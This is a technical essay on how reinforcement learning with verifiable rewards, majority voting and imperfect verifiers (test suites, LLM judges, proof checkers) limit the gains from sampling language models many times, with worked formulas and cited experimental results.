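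Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong attempt's is about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group.

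If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, a group of eight contains no correct attempt with probability (1 − p)^8. For a familiar problem with p = 0.5, this happens about 0.4% of the time. For an unfamiliar problem with p = 0.01, it happens 92% of the time, and doubling the group to 16 attempts only lowers this to 85%. The model therefore learns mainly from problems it can already solve fairly often.

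Training can even make the model worse at the neglected problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026; not the Zhou behind GSM-∞) offers an explanation. All problems share the model's parameters, so updates from easier problems affect harder ones, even though a group of all-wrong answers doesn't reward any of them. These updates concentrate probability on the approaches that work on the easier problems, and a rare correct approach to a hard problem may become too unlikely to appear before training ever reinforces it.

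### Does training widen what sampling can reach?

A model's "reasoning boundary" is the set of problems it can solve at least once within a large sampling budget. If RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent, it should raise pass@1 without changing the boundary. Yang Yue and colleagues reported roughly this in their 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to Cai and colleagues' summary, RLVR often improved pass@1, but at large k the trained models did little better than their base models (the same models before RLVR) and sometimes did worse.

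Zhou's experiment shows the curves meeting. Three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad problems raised average pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. All three runs scored below the base model at 256 samples, but by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, so the safer conclusion is that training greatly improved single attempts without improving results at 256 samples. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, pass@256 rose by one point.

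Zhou also argues that the losses occur on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves between roughly 0.2% and 10% of the time. Coverage of these problems at 256 samples dropped by 39 points. This would matter for unfamiliar tasks, where many success rates may lie in that range, but the supporting counts are inconsistent. The paper lists an average of 654 boundary problems lost after training but only 201 lost problems overall, so the benchmark curves deserve more weight than this breakdown.

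Training doesn't have to reduce coverage. Zhou also tried a version that first draws eight samples from the base model on each problem. If none is correct, training keeps the model close to its original behaviour on that problem. This raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%. The method keeps the base model's rare solutions available for sampling, but it doesn't teach the model any that the base model lacked.

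Other models have responded very differently to plain RLVR. Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, RLVR lowered pass@256 by half a point, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4% and raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%.

The baseline is suspiciously low, so the rise may overstate how much RLVR widened the boundary. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an untrained Qwen3-8B solved 35 of the 60 problems in AIME 2025 and 2026 (58%) in one evaluation with 128 samples per problem. The two teams may have used different versions or settings of the model. If Cai and colleagues' prompt or length limit held the base model back, part of the rise may have come from RLVR teaching it to finish its answers in the expected form.

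Cai and colleagues' own method targets the zero-advantage groups. They draw 256 samples on each training problem to find those that the model solves rarely or not at all. A teacher model writes solutions to 10 problems of each kind, and the model trains on these solutions before a round of ordinary GRPO. After three cycles, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which the base model hadn't solved a problem in 256 samples. The trained models solved 226 of these, but 350 cases in total were unsolved after training, so the models must also have lost 38 that they could solve before.

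The curriculum can expand the range of problems a model can solve, at least for small models on competition mathematics, but the new ideas came partly from the teacher. On Qwen3-8B, plain RLVR outperformed the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

Ring-Zero suggests that the dispute depends partly on when in training studies measure the model. Tang and colleagues applied RLVR to a trillion-parameter model without first training it on worked solutions, and tracked pass@1024 during early training. It rose, then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a "discovery" phase followed by a "sharpening" phase. If so, a study that compares two checkpoints from late in training could find only sharpening, even if the same run had earlier expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

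Tang and colleagues may be right, but other explanations fit the curve too. Some of the early rise could come from the model learning the required answer format. The later plateau could come from the benchmark having few unsolved problems left, since the model reached 89% on AIME 2024 with a single attempt by the end of its first stage. They also write that reinforcement learning can't supply mathematical concepts missing from pretraining. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by withholding a concept.

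### Problems chosen because models failed them

If a benchmark contains only problems that a base model has never solved, any success after training appears to expand the range of problems the model can solve. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built such a benchmark in *MATH-Beyond*. They started with 53,682 problems, kept those that a 7-billion-parameter model failed 16 times, and confirmed the answers with stronger models. Then they gave a range of small open models 1,024 attempts at each problem. The final set has 181 problems that at least one model failed every time, including 41 that none of the base models solved.

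For each trained model, they counted how many of its base model's unsolved problems it could solve in 1,024 attempts:

| Trained model | Type of training | Base model's unsolved problems | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | RLVR | 115 | 5% |
| Nemotron, version 1 | RLVR | 115 | 8% |
| Nemotron, version 2 | RLVR | 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1 | RLVR | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 59% |
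| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66% |

Distillation means training on solutions written by a stronger model. The table shows that models of this size can learn to solve most of these problems. It doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because the training set-ups differed in many other ways, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge.

The RLVR figures are harder to interpret, because a model that fails a problem 1,024 times may still have a small chance of solving it on each attempt. If that chance is 1 in 1,024, the same model with no further training has a 63% chance of "newly" solving the problem in another 1,024 attempts. Xu and colleagues tested this effect by running an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on AIME. The second run solved 7 of the 25 problems that the first had missed, an apparent expansion of 28%. Across 110 such comparisons, the rate was 17.6%. The rate for MATH-Beyond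 could be higher or lower, since it uses different problems and eight times as many samples, but without the same comparison, gains of 5% to 21% don't show that training produced new abilities.

Xu and colleagues then pooled 1,408 attempts per problem from the untrained model and looked at the 22 AIME problems it had solved at most five times. Distillation from a stronger model detectably improved performance on 8 to 11 of them, while three forms of training on the model's own attempts each improved performance on at most two. The methods used the same stream of problems and retained the same volume of data, so this is stronger evidence for the value of a teacher than the MATH-Beyond comparison. But only 10 of the 22 problems went unsolved in every pooled attempt, and the result on those was inconclusive, so the experiment supports the value of a teacher for problems the model rarely solves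 but doesn't yet establish it for problems the model can't solve.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe MATH-Beyond as an out-of-distribution test, arguing that its topics are familiar but its solutions are effectively new to the base models. This comes close to defining unfamiliar problems as the ones that models fail. The problems cover ordinary high-school subjects, and their median difficulty for humans, as rated by GPT-5, is only 4 out of 10. The benchmark is useful for studying training when success rates are very low, but it can't show that unfamiliarity made those rates low.

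### A closer match between familiar and unfamiliar

The evidence that repeated sampling works less well on unfamiliar problems is therefore weaker than it first appears. OMEGA and GSM-∞ show that taking a small number of samples helps less as problems get longer, at least for models up to early 2025. OMEGA's fine-tuning experiments make it likely that a small model also succeeds less often when a problem requires a new combination of skills or a new method, but they didn't match the problems for difficulty or measure coverage. None of these experiments compares familiar and unfamiliar problems that require the same amount of work.

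Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) come closer in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two invented sets of facts about categories and their properties, using made-up words so that none of the facts could have appeared in its earlier training. They then tested it on consequences that the training text had left out. A real-world equivalent would be teaching the model that dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, then testing whether it could conclude that dogs are warm-blooded.

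The two bodies of knowledge had the same depth and number of branches but different names, and five of the seven kinds of category had a different type of property. The model read documents about both. It was then trained to reason about only one of them, first on a few example traces from a more capable model and then with reinforcement learning. The experiment tested whether this training would also help it reason about the other.

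In tests by Chaudhry and colleagues, the reasoning model scored about as high on the unpractised knowledge as on the practised knowledge when it could answer questions by chaining facts together. An alternative method, which added implied facts to the training text in advance, brought no improvement on the body of knowledge for which they had added none. They also drew repeated samples and counted an attempt as correct only if it listed every valid answer and nothing else. Extra attempts helped the reasoning model more than they helped the alternatives on both bodies of knowledge.

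When depth and branching were held equal, this kind of unfamiliarity did little harm. But it is a mild kind, because the model had already read the facts and the same sort of chaining worked in both cases. Results could be quite different on problems that need an unknown method.

Reversing a fact was much harder. In another test, the model learned to describe fictional celebrities when given their names, then had to produce the name from the description. Without written reasoning, it failed even with 16 attempts. After practising reasoning, it did better and improved further with more attempts, though its first answer was still usually wrong. In an example trace, it lists one name after another and compares the facts it learned about each person with the description.

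Reasoning raised the success rate to a low but usable level on a problem that had looked out of reach for sampling. The method depends on the right name coming up as a candidate and on the model recognising it, and Chaudhry and colleagues found that the model often made mistakes in the second step. It did far better when it could look up the full set of facts in the prompt.

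## Picking one answer: voting and imperfect verifiers

In the celebrity test, the model often had the right name among its candidates but gave another as its answer. Drawing a hundred samples creates the same problem, because you can return only one. The usual ways to choose are a vote or a verifier, and both have an accuracy limit that more samples can't raise.

### What a vote converges to

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority vote among 11 samples is right 25% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples is right only 2% of the time, even though the chance that at least one sample is correct is already above 99% with 11 samples. If the model instead gives the correct answer 60% of the time, the same two votes are right 75% and 98% of the time.

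As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. The vote therefore converges to the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Bay and Yearick prove this and conclude that voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. Extra samples improve the vote on those problems and make it worse on the rest, so average accuracy can rise, level off or fall.

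The correct answer can win a vote without a majority. If a model is right 20% of the time and no single wrong answer exceeds 5%, the vote still converges to the correct answer. In the log that Bay and Yearick used to check whether success rates stay constant, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was right more than half the time on only 20% of the MATH-500 problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%.

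Voting accuracy in that log levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples, while coverage reached 88% by 256 samples. Voting was still much better than a single sample, which was right about 27% of the time. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the easier GSM8K problems, single samples were right 77% of the time, voting reached 87%, and coverage reached 100% with 10,000 samples. On MATH, the same model's coverage reached 98%, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that voting stayed near 43%.

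All of these models are old and small, so the gaps are weak evidence of how current models would score. The convergence result applies to any model, but only if separate attempts can give the same answer. Two correct proofs or two good research papers rarely match word for word, so a simple vote can't choose between them.

### Votes on unfamiliar problems

None of these measurements compares familiar problems with unfamiliar ones, so we can only infer that the most common answer will be wrong more often on unfamiliar problems, though that inference is fairly natural.

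A wrong answer is more likely to win the vote when the success rate is low. At p = 0.01, the correct answer wins in the long run only if every wrong answer has a probability below 1%, which requires at least 100 different wrong answers. Models usually concentrate their answers more than that. Bay and Yearick measured this concentration with the effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the answers' squared probabilities. A model that gives 13 answers equally often has an effective number of 13, which was roughly the median in the MATH-500 log. At that value, the most common answer must have a share of at least 1/13, or 7.7%, so a correct answer with a 1% share can't win.

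Unfamiliarity may also make samples more likely to share the same wrong answer. In some of OMEGA's tests, a small model kept using the method it had practised on problems that needed a different one. Carrying out the wrong method correctly produces the same wrong answer every time, whereas arithmetic slips tend to produce many different ones.

Unfamiliarity could instead help voting. A model's wrong answers on an unfamiliar problem might be so scattered that a small cluster of correct answers wins the vote. To find out, researchers would need to compare how errors cluster on familiar and unfamiliar problems with the same success rate.

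### How many accepted answers are correct

A verifier can pick out a rare correct answer because it judges each attempt separately. Its usefulness depends on its true-accept rate t and false-accept rate f, and heavily on the success rate p.

Take a fairly good verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and imagine 10,000 attempts at each of the two hypothetical problems. On the familiar problem, where p = 0.5, the verifier accepts 4,500 of the 5,000 correct attempts and 250 of the 5,000 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted attempts are correct. On the unfamiliar problem, where p = 0.01, it accepts 90 of the 100 correct attempts and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 15% of the accepted attempts are correct. In general,

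share of accepted answers that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The verifier's error rates are the same on both problems. The share drops because many more attempts at the unfamiliar problem are wrong, so the verifier accepts more of them by mistake. If the verifier is also less reliable on the unfamiliar problem, so that f rises to 0.15, the share drops to 6%.

It helps to write the same relationship as odds. The ratio of correct to wrong answers among those accepted is

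[p / (1 − p)] × [t / f]

Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.01 divides the first factor by 99. Keeping 95% of accepted answers correct would then require cutting f from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 2,000.

A harder problem would not necessarily raise f. Iyengar found that one language model judging software fixes was more lenient on easy issues. But even a constant f causes trouble when p is low.

The number of samples does not appear in either formula. Iyengar works out what happens when a system draws n independent samples and returns one of the accepted ones at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Writing s = pt + (1 − p)f for the chance that the verifier accepts any one sample, the chance of returning a correct answer is

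(pt / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^n]

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample. Only the second grows with n. For the unfamiliar problem, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Samples | Verifier accepts at least one | System returns a correct answer | At least one sample is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
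| 1 | 5.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 45% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 15.3% | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 15.4% | over 99.9% |

With ten samples, this verifier does nearly as well as a perfect one. With a thousand, the samples almost certainly include a correct answer, but the system returns a wrong one about 85% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the verifier has the same t and f on every attempt at a problem. Calculations like this seem to describe real verifiers fairly well. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) covers 144 pairings of a solver model with a verifier model. A gain calculated from the verifiers' verdicts predicted the actual gain from resampling until the verifier accepted a solution, and the prediction was closer with up to ten attempts than with up to three.

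When attempts are scarce, a verifier can do more damage by rejecting correct answers than by accepting wrong ones. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs with one attempt at each. Filtering those attempts through a language-model verifier lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Research tasks that take an agent hours could easily have the same problem.

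### Tests that miss bugs

In programming, researchers can measure these limits by using a short test suite as the verifier and a much longer one as the ground truth. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan did this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) with two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then ran the extended suites on the programs that passed the original tests.

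One exercise asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded each number down to an integer passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

When a model resamples until a program passes these tests, its accuracy can't exceed the share of passing programs that are correct, however many samples it draws. Stroebl and colleagues found that this limit was lower for weaker models. In many cases it was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, so the weaker model could never match GPT-4o by sampling more.

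Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, on the HumanEval data and found that it was higher for the stronger model. Wrong programs passed 31% of the time when they came from GPT-4o and 1.5% of the time when they came from Vicuna-7B, possibly because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is a different quantity.

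Both findings can be true because a weak model writes many more wrong programs. If the tests accept every correct program, a model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015 has a ceiling of 88%, while one with p = 0.9 and f = 0.31 has a ceiling of 97%. Iyengar's result also means that evaluators can't assume a test suite's error rate on an old model will hold for a new one.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated when a user should stop sampling. In their scoring, a correct program earned 1, an accepted but wrong program incurred a penalty, and a run with no accepted program scored 0. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

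On a single problem, there would be no reason to stop after five attempts. Each new attempt has the same expected value as the last, so a user should either keep sampling until the verifier accepts an answer or not start at all. Sampling breaks even when the penalty for a wrong answer, divided by the reward for a correct one, equals the odds that an accepted answer is correct. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, sampling is worthwhile if the penalty is less than 18 times the reward on the familiar problem, or less than 0.18 times the reward on the unfamiliar one.

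The best number of attempts is small because easy and hard tasks are mixed together, and we don't know which is which. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval+, where 58% of tasks have a success rate of 0.87 and the rest have 0.13, with t = 1 and f = 0.25. If the penalty equals the reward, the first attempt adds an average of 0.45 per task and the second adds 0.02. By the third attempt, nearly all the tasks still without an accepted program are hard ones. An accepted program on a hard task is more likely to be wrong than right, so the third attempt loses 0.01.

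The best number of attempts therefore depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized, and in this simple model more attempts never hurt if there is no penalty. The best number also varied between model families. For Code Llama, errors became more common only gradually with more attempts, and the best number was much higher when penalties were low. Tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the difference between strong and weak models, so better tests would raise the best performance that repeated sampling can reach.

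### Why a small trial can mislead

Many verifiers give each answer a score, and the user chooses the minimum score an answer needs to be accepted. Raising this threshold lowers both t and f. Plotting t against f for every possible threshold gives the verifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything. Random scores produce a straight diagonal line, and better scores bend the curve towards the top left.

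Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that accuracy on a given problem depends only on p and this curve. They studied best-of-n and rejection sampling, which keeps drawing attempts until one scores above the threshold. For rejection sampling, the accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are correct, with t and f taken from the curve. For best-of-n, it is

1 − n(1 − p) ∫₀¹ [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t(f))]^(n−1) df

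The subtracted part is the chance that a wrong attempt gets the highest score. Any particular attempt is wrong with probability 1 − p. Suppose a share f of wrong attempts and a share t(f) of correct attempts would score higher than this wrong one. The expression in square brackets is then the chance that another attempt scores lower, and this one wins only if all n − 1 others do. The integral averages over the possible values of f, and the factor n is there because any of the n attempts could win.

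With a large enough budget, both methods approach the same accuracy:

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Here m is the slope of the ROC curve at the bottom left. It measures how much more common the very highest scores are among correct answers than among wrong ones, and it plays the same role as t/f earlier. The limit therefore depends entirely on the few answers the verifier scores highest. If some correct answers score above every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

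Going from one sample to two raises best-of-n accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the area under the curve, or equivalently the chance that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random wrong one. Two verifiers with the same A therefore perform identically with two samples, but they can perform differently with a thousand if their curves have very different slopes at the bottom left.

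Dorner and colleagues prove that this makes extrapolation impossible in general. For any budget and any score whose best-of-n accuracy would level off below 100%, there are two other scores with nearly identical results up to that budget, one whose accuracy eventually reaches 100% and one whose accuracy eventually falls to zero. If the slope of the ROC curve only decreases from left to right, accuracy can't fall as n grows, but a small trial still can't show whether it will level off or reach 100%.

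They also saw this in practice. When Qwen3-1.7B answered one GSM8K question and several models scored its attempts, the choice of scorer made almost no difference up to three samples but a clear difference beyond that. On the full GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at low budgets but not at higher ones.

An evaluator who has tested a verifier only with best-of-4 therefore knows little about how well it would work with best-of-1,000. Coverage is also hard to extrapolate, but it can't fall as the number of samples grows.

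### When the highest score goes to a bad answer

Much research output is better or worse rather than right or wrong. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse best-of-n for this case with a simple model. They assume that each attempt has a true quality and a score, that the two together follow a bell-shaped (joint normal) distribution, and that their correlation is ρ. Measuring both in standard deviations from their averages,

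quality = ρ × score + noise

where the noise is independent of the score. Picking the highest score does nothing to select for favourable noise, so the noise in the winning attempt averages zero. The winner's expected quality is ρ times its score. A perfect score would have ρ = 1, so a noisy one achieves ρ times the ideal gain for any number of samples.

The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Picking by a verifier score that has a correlation of ρ = 0.5 with true quality gains only 1.25 standard deviations from the same 100 draws, about what perfect selection gains from six. Matching perfect selection from ten draws would take nearly 600 with this score.

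More samples always help in this model, though by less and less. With real scores, more samples can eventually hurt. Reward models are trained to score outputs. According to Reddy and Karmakar, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2023) found that optimising harder against a fixed reward model kept raising its score, while true quality rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

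Reddy and Karmakar reproduced the pattern in a toy setting where they could check every answer. The task was to find a hidden sequence of four arithmetic operations, and a candidate's quality was the share of eight inputs for which it produced the right output. When they selected candidates by running them, average quality rose from 0.08 with one sample to 0.83 with 2,048. When they selected with a simple learned score, quality peaked at around 512 samples and fell to 0.10 by 2,048. In a larger version of the task, quality under the learned score levelled off instead of falling.

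They also found that, outside the bell-curve model, a score's correlation with quality was a poor guide to how well it picked answers. In the larger task, a score with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 0.32 of what a perfect check did with 4,096 samples. Some language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 0.74 of what a perfect check did with 32 samples. The judges' scores matched quality poorly overall, but they ranked the best candidates well, and best-of-n only uses the top of the ranking.

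Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why accuracy can rise and then fall. Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct attempt beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose correct attempts have a higher average score, but the scores of wrong attempts are more spread out. With a few samples, the difference in averages matters most and accuracy improves. With many samples, the highest wrong score climbs faster than the highest correct one and eventually overtakes it. For bell-shaped scores, this happens at roughly

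n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct attempts and 1.25 for wrong ones, n* is about 3,000. Raising the standard deviation for wrong attempts to 1.5 lowers n* to about 7, so a modest change in the spread greatly changes how long sampling helps.

The formula is a first approximation that ignores p and treats correct and wrong attempts as about equally numerous. At p = 0.01 there are 99 wrong attempts for every correct one, so a wrong attempt should rank first much sooner than the formula predicts.

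Yano and colleagues suggest estimating n* during a run and stopping early. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher average contains the correct answers. This assumption removes the need for an answer key, but it could easily fail on an unfamiliar problem, where the high-scoring group might consist of plausible mistakes.

### Sound verifiers and independent errors

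A sound verifier, which never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0), has no such ceiling. Every accepted answer is correct whatever the value of p, and the chance of finding one in n samples is 1 − (1 − pt)^n, the ordinary coverage formula with pt in place of p. If the verifier rejects half of the correct answers, finding one takes roughly twice as many samples, but the answer is just as trustworthy. A proof checker comes close to this, provided someone has stated the right theorem.

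A very low f can be almost as good as f = 0. Iyengar proves that a nonzero f lowers a verifier's success rate by at most n × f. If f is 1 in 100,000, a run of 1,000 samples loses at most one percentage point. But this bound is only useful if someone has measured f on similar problems, and measuring such a small rate takes a very large number of answers already labelled as wrong.

Several mediocre verifiers can also work well together if their errors are independent. If a system accepts an answer only when all k verifiers accept it, t becomes t^k and f becomes f^k. For the unfamiliar problem with p = 0.01, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 15% with one verifier to 77% with two and 98% with three. Three verifiers together would still accept 73% of the correct attempts.

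When language models act as judges, their errors are far from independent. Iyengar looked at eight judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. On average, the judges accepted about half of these answers. If their errors were independent, at least six of the eight would accept the same wrong answer about 15% of the time, but they did so a third of the time. Bay and Yearick cite a result by Guneet Kohli in which nine judge models made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes.

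Even a small overlap in the judges' errors matters when correct answers are rare. Suppose 1% of answers are correct (p = 0.01), and 2% of wrong answers are convincing enough that every judge accepts them. Then at most about a third of the accepted answers would be correct, however many judges were used, even if they accepted every correct answer.

Taking a majority of repeated verdicts can backfire for the same reason. Iyengar compared a single verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine. On MATH-500, the majority accepted 2.6% more correct answers than the single verdict and 5.2% more wrong ones, and accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted 7% more correct answers and a quarter fewer wrong ones. With 64 attempts per question, accuracy on GPQA rose by 4.8 percentage points.

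More elaborate combinations can be just as sensitive to the kind of problem. Weaver merges the scores of many weak verifiers into one. In Iyengar's analysis, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, worse than a single verdict from one judge.

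## How reliable language models are as judges, from school mathematics to research proposals

A verifier's true-accept rate t and false-accept rate f limit what repeated sampling can achieve. When the verifier is a language model, researchers can measure these rates directly on problems with an answer key. For proofs, papers and research ideas, someone first has to work out the right verdict, and experts often disagree.

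### Problems with an answer key

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025; a different Zhou from the two cited earlier) examined separately how the problem, the solver and the judge itself might affect judging. Fifteen models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) attempted 2,347 mathematics problems 64 times each, along with about 2,100 questions on general knowledge and logic. Every model then judged a sample of every model's solutions without seeing the answer key. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

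On harder problems, judges rejected more of the correct solutions (t fell) but didn't consistently accept more of the wrong ones (f showed no clear trend). The extra rejections probably happen because a judge often solves the problem itself and compares answers. If its own answer is wrong, a correct solution looks wrong too. When Zhou and colleagues had another model read the judges' working, it found such errors in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

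The false-accept rate depended mostly on which model wrote the solution. On problems that every model got wrong at least once, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Weak solvers often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong solvers tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Iyengar found a similar pattern with test suites, which passed more of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of Vicuna-7B's.

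That difference is enough to make a judge nearly useless. If half of each solver's solutions are correct and the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones, filtering would raise the share of correct solutions from 50% to 75% for the weaker solver, but only to 53% for the stronger one.

A better judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where judging accuracy rose almost in step with the judge's own ability to solve problems. On mathematics problems that the models solved only 10% to 30% of the time, accuracy levelled off at around 65% even for the best judges. Chance is 50%, because the score averages t and 1 − f. On hard logic questions, judges did worse than chance.

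Current models would find many of these "hard" problems easy, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The pattern may still hold, because difficulty was relative to the models in the study. If unfamiliar problems behave like difficult ones, a judge will reject more of the few correct attempts, and the system will need more samples to compensate. But the experiment varied difficulty, not familiarity, and an unfamiliar problem might also raise f.

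### Models judging their own answers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* covers 37 models on nine benchmarks and compares three kinds of judge: the solver itself, another model from the same family, and a model from a different family. It measures the gain from a judge as the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's original accuracy. Self-verification produced the smallest gain, and judges from other families produced the largest. The gain shrank as the judge's own solutions became more similar to the solver's.

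The researchers conclude that models favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As models got better at solving problems, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Another possible cause, besides favouritism, is that some models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already looked for mistakes once has fewer left to find when it checks again.

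A strong solver also leaves less room for improvement. A judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 would raise a solver's accuracy from 40% to 67%, but from 90% only to 96%. A strong model that judges itself is always judging a strong solver, and Zhou and colleagues found that strong solvers' mistakes are harder for almost any judge to catch. When it judges other families, many of the solvers are weaker. This difference could explain much of why strong models look particularly bad at judging themselves. It wouldn't explain why self-verification gains least on average, since every model appears as both solver and judge.

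Using a judge from another family is therefore sensible and takes little extra effort, though models from different families still share many errors. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic, perhaps because a judge can redo a calculation but can't work out a fact it never learned.

### Mathematical proofs

A proof can reach a true conclusion by invalid steps, so someone has to read it. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that the usual way of testing proof judges can be badly misleading (*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*).

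OPC is a collection of proofs by language models that people marked as correct or incorrect. The human markers were right an estimated 90.4% of the time, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them on 87.7% of the test proofs. A much better judge could hardly score higher, because its correct judgments would count as errors wherever the human markers were wrong.

Mahdavi and colleagues also wrote a rule that ignores the mathematics. It rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle", accepts any other proof that contains a row of three dashes, and rejects the rest. The rule scored 65%, ahead of GPT-4.1. It works because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, often separated sections with dashes. A small classifier that could not follow an argument scored 75%, more than five points above Claude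 Sonnet 4.

To remove these shortcuts, they built a second test from 19 hard competition problems with whole-number answers. For each problem, they collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. A right answer can come from bad reasoning, so a judge may be justified in rejecting it. Accepting a solution with a wrong answer is always an error. Their published figures for one judge, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B, imply roughly these rates under different prompts:

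| Judge's instructions | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose prompt | 75% | 54% | 58% |
| Proof prompt from OPC | 67% | 44% | 60% |
| Stricter proof prompt | 16% | 8% | 65% |
| OPC prompt, after reinforcement learning | 17% | 10% | 63% |

The choice of prompt greatly affects how many answers the judge accepts, but not how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. Even with the strictest prompt, the judge accepted right answers only about twice as often as wrong ones.

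The last row is the most useful. Mahdavi and colleagues trained the judge on OPC's human marks, then tested it on 204 competition proofs, few of which were correct. The share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%, but this is weak evidence of better judging. The stricter prompt reached 58% without any training, and on the balanced test, training had mainly made the judge stricter. The researchers suspect that it learned to detect poor presentation, such as missing justifications, rather than false mathematics.

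A judge can also miss a false statement because the proof presents it as common knowledge. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, call presenting a false statement this way premise smuggling. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash attempt three of the ten unpublished research questions in *First Proof*. One question asks whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself. The two are not equivalent, but in all three attempts the model argued that they were. In one attempt, it called a false claim "a fundamental result" and reasoned correctly from there.

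All eight proofs they collected were flawed, and each relied on at least one unsupported claim. Their checking tool searched for phrases such as "well-known" and passed the surrounding text to a smaller Gemini model. It found a real fault in four of the eight proofs and raised no false alarms. With a sample of eight, the true detection rate could be from about 16% to 84%. The sample also included no sound proofs on which to test the tool.

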